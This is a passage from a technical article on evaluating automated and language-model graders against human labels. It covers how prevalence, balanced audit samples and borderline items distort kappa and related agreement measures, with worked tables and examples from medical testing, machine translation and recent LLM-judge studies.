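Both results look less odd given the counts. In the second row, at least one rater said "no" to 20 items, but both said "no" to only 5 of them. If "no" is the label that matters, these raters mostly disagree about which items should get it. In the fourth row, A said "yes" to 83% of the items B labeled "yes" and 50% of those B labeled "no", compared with 64% and 50% in the third row. The labels in the fourth row are therefore more closely related, even though the raters differ in strictness. An auditor can often correct that difference by moving the decision threshold.

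### Kappa when the error rates stay fixed

Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence. Let p be the prevalence, f the share of items the grader flags, and J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The grader and the human both say "yes" to a share p × sensitivity of the items, where chance would give p × f. The difference works out at p(1 − p)J. Their agreement on "no" exceeds chance by the same amount, so observed agreement minus chance agreement is 2p(1 − p)J. One minus chance agreement is p(1 − f) + f(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second and simplifying gives

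kappa = J / (J + ½ [(1 − specificity)/p + (1 − sensitivity)/(1 − p)])

The formula divides the false positive rate (1 − specificity) by the prevalence, so even a low false positive rate has a big effect when a behaviour is rare. The grader in the table labels 90% of positives and 90% of negatives correctly, so its raw agreement is 0.90 in every row.

| Prevalence | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Kappa |
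|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 0.14 |

Kappa doesn't always fall as a behaviour gets rarer. It peaks at a prevalence of 50% only if the grader's two error rates are equal. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, the peak is near 20%. A grader with no false positives has its highest kappa when positives are very rare. The grader in the Gemini sycophancy audit had no false positives, and its kappa was 0.78 at a prevalence of 12%. With the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.67 in a balanced sample and 0.80 at a prevalence of 1%.

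Balanced samples therefore make graders that raise false alarms look more reliable than they are. Most graders raise some false alarms across thousands of transcripts, and at any fixed false positive rate above zero, kappa approaches zero as the behaviour becomes rarer.

### What a 50/50 audit measures

At a prevalence of 50%, the formula reduces to kappa = J. An auditor who draws 100 positives and 100 negatives at random, and finds that the grader labels 90 of each correctly, will report a kappa of 0.80. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, the same grader has a kappa of 0.14 on the full set. In every 1,000 transcripts, it would flag 9 of the 10 positives along with 99 negatives. None of the audited items was unusually easy, and the grader's error rates didn't change. The auditor measured J correctly, but anyone who takes 0.80 as the deployed grader's kappa will greatly overestimate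 it.

*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page, recommends planning reliability studies with a balance of positives and negatives, because an uneven split lowers kappa even when percentage agreement stays the same. Balancing makes an experiment efficient when positives are rare. But Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias an estimate of agreement.

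An auditor can put the sensitivity and specificity from a balanced sample into the formula to estimate kappa at the true prevalence. For rare behaviours this estimate may be very imprecise. Suppose the grader finds 90 of 100 positives and raises no false alarms on 100 negatives. The true false positive rate could still be about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At a prevalence of 1%, kappa would be 0.95 if the false positive rate were zero and 0.36 if it were 3%. The auditor would need many more negatives to tell these two cases apart, but negatives are easy to collect.

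All of this assumes that the auditor balanced the sample by the true label, for instance by using a set of known positives. Auditors more often balance it by the grader's own label, as several of the studies described earlier did. Sensitivity and specificity in the sample then differ from those in the population. The share of flags that are correct and the share of unflagged items that are truly negative stay the same, and kappa in the sample equals the sum of these two shares minus one. For the grader in the table at a prevalence of 5%, kappa in the sample is 0.32, below its population value of 0.43, because two-thirds of its flags are wrong and flags make up half the sample.

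In the invented example with 10,000 transcripts, where 80% of the flags were correct, balancing the sample by flag increased kappa instead. An audit with 50 flagged transcripts and 50 drawn at random from all the unflagged ones would average a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.58 in the population and 0.79 in the audit that also left out the middle band.

### A defect in kappa, or a correct report?

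Many researchers regard kappa's dependence on prevalence as a defect. Two graders with identical error rates can have very different kappas if one is tested on a common behaviour and the other on a rare one, so a fixed standard such as "kappa above 0.6" is stricter for one than for the other. Critics have proposed several replacements for kappa.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa of Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, sets chance agreement to one half. It therefore equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, which is 0.70 for each of the top two rows in the first table and 0.20 for each of the bottom two. This means PABAK adds no information beyond raw agreement.

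Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 as a more stable coefficient in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' "yes" rates. For the top two rows it gives 0.70 and 0.81, so the lopsided table now scores higher.

Vach and Gerke (2023) examine whether AC1 can replace kappa. The algebra gives a strong reason to doubt it, because AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. AC1's term for chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two raters *disagree* if each says "yes" at random at rate π. This term shrinks as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's chance term grows. At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises with skew and kappa falls.

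Shankar and Bangdiwala compared these and other coefficients over the whole range of prevalence, holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. They recommend Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, which is the sum of the squared agreement counts divided by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each category. They found that it stayed closest to raw agreement across the tables they tried, which is an advantage only if raw agreement is the right benchmark.

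Other statisticians think kappa's behaviour is correct. Werner Vach titled a 2005 paper *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, and Hoehler (2000) analysed the paradoxes in terms of sensitivity and specificity, much as the formula above does. Their argument rests largely on what reliability means. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* explains that, under a model Kraemer published in 1979, kappa is also an intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in labels reflects real differences between items. When 99% of items are negative, there are few real differences, so the same error rates account for more of the variation in labels. A reliability coefficient should then fall, just as a correlation falls when the range of scores is narrow.

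Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, relate kappa to the effect of labelling errors on later analysis. Random errors make the association between two things look weaker than it is, and under certain conditions kappa indicates how much weaker. If a researcher is testing whether a training method is associated with some behaviour, a grader's errors will weaken the measured association more when the behaviour is rare than when it is common, and a low kappa is a fair warning of this.

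The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kappa depends on both the grader and the population, so it is unsuitable for someone who wants a property of the grader that carries over to other datasets. Someone who wants to know how far to trust the labels in one dataset needs a measure that reflects that dataset's prevalence, and kappa is suitable as long as the audit sample has the same prevalence.

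### A grader that always answers "no"

One simple test of the replacements is to apply them to a useless grader. The table compares the grader that has 90% sensitivity and specificity with one that always answers "no", at 5% prevalence. It also includes agreement on positives (twice the "both yes" count divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both raters) and the equivalent figure for negatives.

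| Measure | 90% right on each class | Always "no" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B-statistic | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on negatives | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| J | 0.80 | 0.00 |

PABAK, AC1 and the B-statistic all rank the useless grader above the useful one. The calculations are correct. The useful grader makes 10 errors per 100 items and the useless one makes 5, so if a false alarm were as bad as a missed case, never flagging anything would be the better policy. But an alignment evaluation is usually meant to find the rare cases, so a measure that scores a grader higher for ignoring them is a poor basis for choosing a grader.

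The article *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* favors reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein also suggested in response to their own paradoxes. This makes the useless grader easy to spot, because its agreement is 0.00 on positives and 0.97 on negatives. But agreement on positives is the F1 score used in machine learning, and it changes with prevalence much as kappa does. For the useful grader it is 0.90 in a balanced sample, 0.47 at 5% prevalence and 0.15 at 1%, so reporting the two numbers separately doesn't make a balanced audit representative.

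### Choices in recent papers

Papers from 2026 deal with skewed labels in several ways, and the counts behind their figures often tell more than the coefficient they chose.

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two tax-law experts score a language model's summaries of Italian court decisions from 1 to 5. When scoring the summaries' form, the experts gave the same score to 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11, while AC2, a weighted version of AC1, was 0.98. The paper reports AC2 in its main results and kappa in an appendix, and calls the negative value a textbook case of the kappa paradox.

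The published averages are enough to reconstruct the scores. One expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two different summaries a 4, and all the other scores were 5s. AC2 correctly reflects that both experts thought nearly all the summaries were well written. But their scores provide no evidence that they could agree on which ones were worse, and this is what kappa captures. With so few low scores, chance alone would usually produce no overlap, so the kappa of −0.11 isn't evidence of real conflict either.

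Much the same thing happened with graders in *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), where three language models judged whether a weak model had failed on prompts designed to break it. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11 because nearly every verdict was "fail". These figures fit a total of 30 prompts, although the paper reports 45. With 30 prompts, one judge would have passed one response and the others three each, with no two judges passing the same one. Khandelwal advises treating a kappa near zero as a sign of skewed labels, not as proof that the judges are unrelated. The paper also reports that the panel never split on reasoning prompts but did on a third of the instruction-following ones.

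Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, leave out kappa because it is known to collapse on skewed data. They report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 for the annotators who validated their test items. For 200 pairs of answers meant to be equivalent, these were 92.0%, 0.840 and 0.918. Both annotators called 183 of the pairs equivalent. At least one annotator saw a difference in the other 17, and they gave the same label to only one of those. The figures support the claim that most pairs are equivalent, but they don't show that the annotators could pick out the exceptions. On another 100 pairs, which had a real difference in quality, the annotators agreed on every item, including the nine that didn't get the majority label. Kappa would have been 1 there, so leaving it out also hid a strong result.

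Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient. They had no human reference labels and measured only whether language-model judges were consistent with themselves and each other. Two of the judges labeled whether responses to requests for things like financial advice were refusals. Each judge's own labels matched across six languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. The paper says raw agreement helps to separate real inconsistency from an effect of skewed labels, but warns that raw agreement alone can greatly overstate how consistent judges are.

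*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) shows how high raw agreement can hide a failure to catch faulty items. It tested whether language models can check the items of a grammar benchmark, in which each item is a pair of sentences and one is supposed to be more acceptable. About 20 people judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. When models picked the better sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the 19 faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

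A validator that approved everything would be right about 329 of the 348 pairs (94.5%), which also beats the five-person panel. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest agreement of the models, but a rough calculation from its precision and recall gives it a J of only about 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for one person. These estimates are imprecise because only 19 pairs are faulty, but ranking the validators by J gives a very different order from ranking them by agreement.

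### Weighted kappa for scores

For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. It is equal to

1 − (average squared difference) / (variance of grader scores + variance of human scores + squared difference between their averages)

Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa falls when one rater is consistently stricter. But it still divides the errors by the spread of the scores, so it rises in an extreme sample. In the straight-line model from the previous section, if both sets of scores have the same average and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.55, weighted kappa is 0.55 in the population, 0.18 in the middle half by grader score, and 0.73 in the top and bottom tenths combined.

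These differences matter because testing organisations commonly accept an automated essay scoring model if its weighted kappa or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70 (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*). They use this threshold because the model then accounts for about half of the variance. The usual rules also require weighted kappa to be no more than 0.10 below that between two human raters, and the average scores to differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The grader in the example would fail the 0.70 test on a random sample of essays but pass it on a sample of very good and very bad ones.

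Comparing grader-human agreement with agreement between two humans helps if both are measured on the same essays, because a wide spread in essay quality will usually inflate both figures. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the two figures can rise by different amounts.

Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative to weighted kappa based on a response's "true score", the average it would get from many human raters. The alternative measures how much better the automated score predicts the true score than guessing the overall average would. Unlike weighted kappa, it removes the effect of noise in individual human ratings. For one test item, weighted kappa was 0.86 and the average human and automated scores were almost identical, but the alternative measure was only 0.25. Like weighted kappa, it still depends on which responses are in the sample, because it divides by the variance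 of the true scores.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Evaluators often want to know which of two models misbehaves more. To choose a grader for this, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* using either Youden's J or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so both measures rank graders in the same order. A grader that always answers "no" or guesses at random has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

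Their argument follows from the formula for the reported share in the first section. If two models differ in their true rates of a behaviour, and the grader has the same error rates on both, then

reported difference = J × true difference

A grader with a J of 0.5 shrinks a true difference of ten percentage points to five. Kappa doesn't directly show how much a difference will shrink. Collot and colleagues reject it because it changes with prevalence and because it measures consistency between raters, when the goal is accuracy against known answers.

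They compare two real graders on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The kappas and reported shares below follow from their counts.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Reported share of violations | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Grader B scores higher than A on raw agreement and kappa, but lower on J. In a balanced sample kappa would equal J, so A would have the higher kappa. An auditor who chooses between these graders by kappa could therefore reverse the choice just by changing the mix of positives and negatives.

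A grader can have a high J and still report an inaccurate share. Grader A preserves differences between models better than B, but reports more than twice the true rate of violations. Estimating the rate itself requires correcting for the error rates or using B.

J also doesn't account for sampling noise. A grader that flags many items adds random variation to the comparison, and the number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to f(1 − f)/J², where f is again the share flagged. In another example from Collot and colleagues, the prevalence is 20%. One grader has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has 0.20 and 1.00. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 against 0.20, but it would need about a third more responses to detect the same small difference, because its extra detections don't make up for the noise from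 its false alarms.

Collot and colleagues did include noise in a simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three graders and five models to rank. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best grader 75.2% of the time. Of the three other measures tested, which didn't include kappa, the best found it 70.7% of the time and raw agreement 67.5%. The simulated graders had sensitivities and false positive rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so about half were worse than guessing. The behaviour was also seldom rare. The advantage of balanced accuracy might shrink or disappear when the graders are all decent and the behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts.

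J is useful for a balanced audit because its expected value doesn't depend on the proportion of positives. But this holds only if the audited positives are as hard to recognise as positives in general, and likewise for the negatives. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, argued that the usual criticism of kappa assumed a very specific model of how people make diagnoses, and proposed a more general one based on signal detection theory, in which the chance of a positive label varies from case to case. If an auditor fills the positive half of a sample with blatant examples, sensitivity rises, which raises J.

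## Clear cases and borderline cases

Sensitivity is an average over all the positives in a sample, and some positives are easier to recognise than others. A grader might catch nearly every transcript in which a model openly threatens a user, but only half of those in which it subtly distorts the truth. Its sensitivity then depends on how many of each the sample contains, and its specificity depends in the same way on the mix of negatives. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test's error rates change with the mix of clear and borderline cases, even if the illness is equally common in every sample.

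### An example with prevalence held fixed

Suppose a grader has a fixed accuracy on each of four types of transcript. The table shows how it would do on three sets of transcripts, all with a prevalence of 10%.

| | Grader correct | Target population | Mostly clear audit | Mostly borderline audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear positives | 95% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Borderline positives | 50% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
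| Clear negatives | 99% | 80% | 89% | 30% |
| Borderline negatives | 80% | 10% | 1% | 60% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| **Specificity** | | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| **Raw agreement** | | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| **Kappa** | | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The grader misses 32% of positives in the population but under 10% in the audit, where most cases are clear. Raw agreement is also higher in the audit. In the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts, raw agreement fell because that audit also changed the share of flagged items.

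The next table separates this effect from the effect of prevalence on kappa. Only the prevalence changes from row to row; the mix of clear and borderline cases stays the same within the positives and within the negatives.

| Mix of cases | Kappa at 1% prevalence | Kappa at 10% | Kappa at 50% | J at any prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As in the population | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mostly clear | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

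J is constant along each row but differs between the rows, so switching from kappa to J doesn't remove the spectrum effect. Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove it either. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, an auditor with a balanced sample of mostly clear cases could use the formula from the previous section to convert a kappa of 0.89 to 0.58, but the true value would be 0.27.

The error also distorts the prevalence estimate. At 1% prevalence and with the population's mix of cases, this grader would flag 3.8% of transcripts. An auditor who corrected that figure with the error rates from the audit of mostly clear cases would estimate a prevalence of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

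Comparisons between models can also be wrong. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of transcripts, but nine-tenths of the first model's positives are clear and nine-tenths of the second's are borderline. If both models' negatives are like the population's, the grader will flag about 12% of the first model's transcripts and 8% of the second's. The rule that a reported difference equals J times the true difference fails here because it assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models. If a developer's training made misbehaviour subtler but no rarer, the measured rate would still fall.

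### Evidence from medical tests

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper in which Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a continuous trait such as blood sugar. A doctor diagnoses diabetes when the true value is above a cut-off, but can only measure that value with some error. People far from the cut-off will get the right diagnosis despite the error, while people close to it may not. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off.

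Their simulations show how much this can matter when prevalence stays the same, in this case at 20%. When the trait followed a single bell-shaped distribution, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the healthy and the sick formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. At these rates, 19% of positive results would be wrong in the first population and 4% in the second.

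Prevalence and difficulty often change together. When Usher-Smith and colleagues moved the whole distribution down so that fewer people were ill, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, because more of the remaining patients were only just ill. Much the same could happen to a grader when a new version of a model behaves better overall, because the remaining misbehaviour may be milder. The kappa formula's assumption of fixed error rates would then be only approximately true.

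Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe a well-known case, a blood test for bowel cancer, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Researchers measured a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen in 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum. Levels were high in 35 of them and much lower in healthy people, which suggested that doctors might use the test for diagnosis or even screening. Later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other bowel disorders. Accuracy "plummeted", and doctors abandoned both uses. The first estimate was probably about right for the patients it covered. High levels in 35 of 36 patients put the test's sensitivity for advanced cancer at 85% or more with 95% confidence, so sampling error can't explain the early result.

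Two groups of researchers tried to measure the typical size of the effect. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, excluding any that Lijmer's group had used. Both groups used regression to compare differently designed studies of the same test. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it.

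Lijmer's group found that studies comparing patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold increase would raise a test's sensitivity and specificity from 80% each to about 87%. Rutjes's group found a ratio of 4.9 for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, which would raise both to about 90%. But only five studies had this design, so the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Those five came from two meta-analyses, one with a severe overestimate and the other, on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, with a much smaller one.

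Rutjes's group also found an effect in the opposite direction. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose patients by their symptoms. The researchers suggested that the most obviously ill and most obviously healthy patients may not get the test, leaving the doubtful cases.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* shows that a single odds ratio can hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that separate control groups and disease severity affect accuracy, generally sensitivity more than specificity. But the size of the effect is hard to predict. One analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant average effect of using separate controls, but large differences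 between meta-analyses. An auditor therefore can't use a standard correction for a grader that did well on clear cases.

### Outlier systems in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into a related problem well before language models became common graders. Their automatic metrics score translations, often by comparing them with human ones. The annual Conference on Machine Translation judges each metric by how well its scores for whole systems correlate with human scores. In 2019 the leading metrics had correlations of up to about 0.9. But for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers left out more of the weaker systems, and it was close to zero or negative when only the best four remained.

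*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined these results and found that a few unusually bad systems caused some of the high correlations. The table gives examples for three metrics. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, YiSi-1 compares the translation's meaning with the reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with the original text.

| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
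|---|---|---:|---:|
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Finnish | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

Removing 2 of the 22 English–German systems eliminated the correlation between YiSi-2's scores and human judgment. The correlation had come from YiSi-2 giving a very bad system a very low score.

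Simple algebra shows how one system can do this. Take n systems whose metric scores have no correlation with their human scores, and add one system that is d standard deviations below their average on both. The correlation becomes

r = d² / (d² + n + 1)

With ten ordinary systems and one that is five standard deviations below them, r is 0.69. If that one system is ten standard deviations below, r is 0.90. As before, r rises because the range is wider, but here nearly all the extra spread comes from one system.

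An outlier can also lower a correlation. In the English–Russian case, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and the correlation became strongly negative. Such an error is evidence against the metric, so Mathur and colleagues advise reporting the correlation both with and without outliers. They identify outliers from the human scores alone, using distances from the median because an extreme system inflates the standard deviation and can therefore go undetected.

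They were more cautious about the falling correlations among the best systems, because correlations based on four similar systems are very unstable. In German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. When they measured correlations over a fixed-size window of systems, moving from the worst to the best, they found no consistent trend with quality. The metrics seemed to struggle with any small group of similar systems, good or bad, and some of the apparent failure was noise.

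Some of that noise comes from the human scores. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, note that averaging a few human ratings gives an unbiased but noisy score, while a metric's score is biased but varies less. A metric can therefore be more likely than a small human sample to pick the better of two systems that are close in quality. But human noise explained little of the metrics' overall error. Over 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore, one of the better metrics, disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs, and only 0.3 percentage points came from noise in the human labels. Most of the rest was bias, which a larger test set wouldn't remove.

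### Close and distant models in MT-Bench

The best-known early result for a language-model grader has the same pattern. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, leaving out ties.

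The six models were very unequal. On writing questions, GPT-4's win rate was 61% and LLaMA-13B's was 15%. The overall agreement of 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons, so a different choice of models would have changed it. Guessing would produce 50% agreement when there are no ties, so 70% on the closest pairs is modest.

In a separate test with even closer pairs, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate two answers to each question, then asked GPT-4 to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time. The researchers note that this was a harsh test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

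### Newer graders on easy and hard items

GPT-4 and the translation metrics of 2019 are now outdated, but newer graders also do much worse on hard items. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders can tell if a response meets one specific requirement of an instruction. They ran four graders on both an easy set and a hard set. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, and the J calculated from it.

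| Grader | Easy items | Hard items | J, easy | J, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 90% | 64% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 87% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 56% | 0.69 | 0.12 |

If two models truly differed by ten percentage points, GPT-4o's grades would show a difference of about seven points on items like those in the easy set and about one point on items like those in the hard set. As graders, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b look equally good on the easy set but are 12 points apart on the hard set. An audit that used only easy items could therefore fail to show which of two graders is better.

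The way Pan and colleagues built the two sets affects these numbers. Four strong graders first judged every requirement, and the researchers discarded those on which all four agreed. The graders then judged the remaining requirements again, one at a time, and those on which all four agreed this time went into the easy set. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, served as tiebreakers for the rest, and the hard set contains the requirements on which these two agreed. The easy set therefore leaves out the easiest requirements, and the hard set leaves out the most disputed ones. Choosing hard requirements by disagreement among graders also guarantees that similar graders will do badly on them.

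The labels matched human judgment on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so even a perfect grader would probably score well below 100%. The best score on the hard set was 85%, by o3, which had helped to label the set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, GPT-5.1 72% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 56%.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems because a program supplies the reference scores and the difficulty levels are properties of the tasks. It tests how well graders evaluate AI agents' calls to software tools. When GPT-5 graded one small agent model without seeing the correct answers, its alignment with the reference was 87% on easy tasks, 82% on medium ones and 73% on hard ones. The six main graders were within about two points of each other on easy tasks, and their alignment was 14 to 17 points lower on hard ones. The drop was still 7 to 13 points when they were shown the correct answers, so not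 knowing the answer explains only part of it.

### Why errors on close pairs may not matter

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a similar drop when graders compared two texts, but they think researchers worry about it too much. They asked six language models which of two school texts was easier to understand, showing each pair in both orders. Teachers had already compared the texts, so Brocai and Becker knew how far apart the two texts in each pair were. The table shows how often each grader chose the same text both times and how well the ranking built from its choices correlated with the teachers' ranking.

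| Grader | Same choice, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice, most distant quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-12B was among the least consistent on close pairs, yet it produced one of the two best rankings. Their explanation uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. Each text has a strength θ, and the probability that text i beats text j is

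P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the strengths are nearly equal, the model gives each result a probability close to one half. Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the difference in strength, which is near zero for a close pair and large for a distant one. Random errors on close pairs also tend to average out over many comparisons.

Brocai and Becker tested the argument by simulating graders that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. Those that made more of their mistakes on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. Among the real graders, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. These correlations come from only 12 combinations of grader and text collection, but they fit the theory.

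An audit of clear comparisons can be quite informative if the grader will rank a widely spread set of items, but it is a poor guide when the grader must make close calls. An alignment evaluation that counts transcripts above a threshold depends heavily on those near the threshold, and most of the missed positives in the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts were in the middle band. Best-of-n selection also requires choosing between similar answers. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as graders improve and as researchers compare leading models that perform almost equally well.

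### Whether stronger graders solve the problem

A good enough grader would be right about borderline items too, and the choice of items would then hardly matter. Suppose a grader is equally accurate on all clear items and equally accurate on all borderline ones. An audit then inflates raw agreement by

(share of clear items in audit − share in population) × (accuracy on clear items − accuracy on borderline items)

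The inflation disappears if the second difference is zero, however good or bad the grader is overall. In the newer results, this difference varies but is still large for many graders. In Pan and colleagues' data, it was 14 points for gpt-oss-120b and 28 for GPT-4o.

Improving a grader can also make an audit more misleading in relative terms. If 20% of the items in a population are borderline and the audit includes none of them, a grader that is right on 95% of clear items and 60% of borderline ones has an error rate of 12% in the population and 5% in the audit. A better grader, right on 99.5% and 80%, has error rates of 4.4% and 0.5%. The gap falls from 7 percentage points to about 4, but the population error rate is now about nine times the audit's, up from 2.4 times. For someone who relies on a grader because it almost never fails, the ratio may matter more than the gap.

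Selecting items that seem clear to people can still leave many that are hard for a strong grader. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals they preferred. They kept only labels that the researchers gave with strong confidence, after a discussion of disagreements. On the remaining 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human expert. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

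*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) studies this mismatch in the grading of summaries. It separates a summary's quality from how hard the summary is to judge, and warns that people and models may give similar scores overall but have trouble with different items. Features of the summary, its source and the system that wrote it partly predict which items are easy for people but hard for models. An auditor could use these predictions to send more of those items to human raters.

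A grader's own stated confidence may be less useful for finding borderline cases. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested graders on the relevance of search results, and one model's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. When the graders chose a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time, but they often called a tie between a good passage and a bad one.

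Finally, there may be a limit to how well any grader can do on borderline items, because people disagree about them. Prolific, a company that supplies human raters, tried to predict which of two responses a person would prefer and was wrong about 34% of the time, mostly on close calls. Having a language model read both responses and pick the winner changed accuracy by about one point. If two people agree on only 70% of the borderline items in an audit, a grader that agrees with them 70% of the time may be doing as well as another person would. An auditor can check this by having at least two people label the borderline items independently and comparing the grader with them on those items alone.

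## Leaving out ties and disputed items

Researchers often drop tied comparisons, transcripts on which the raters split, or anything a rater marked "ambiguous" before they calculate agreement. Most of the items left have a clear answer, so this is extreme-case sampling done after labelling. Unlike picking extreme items in advance, it adds no statistical power.

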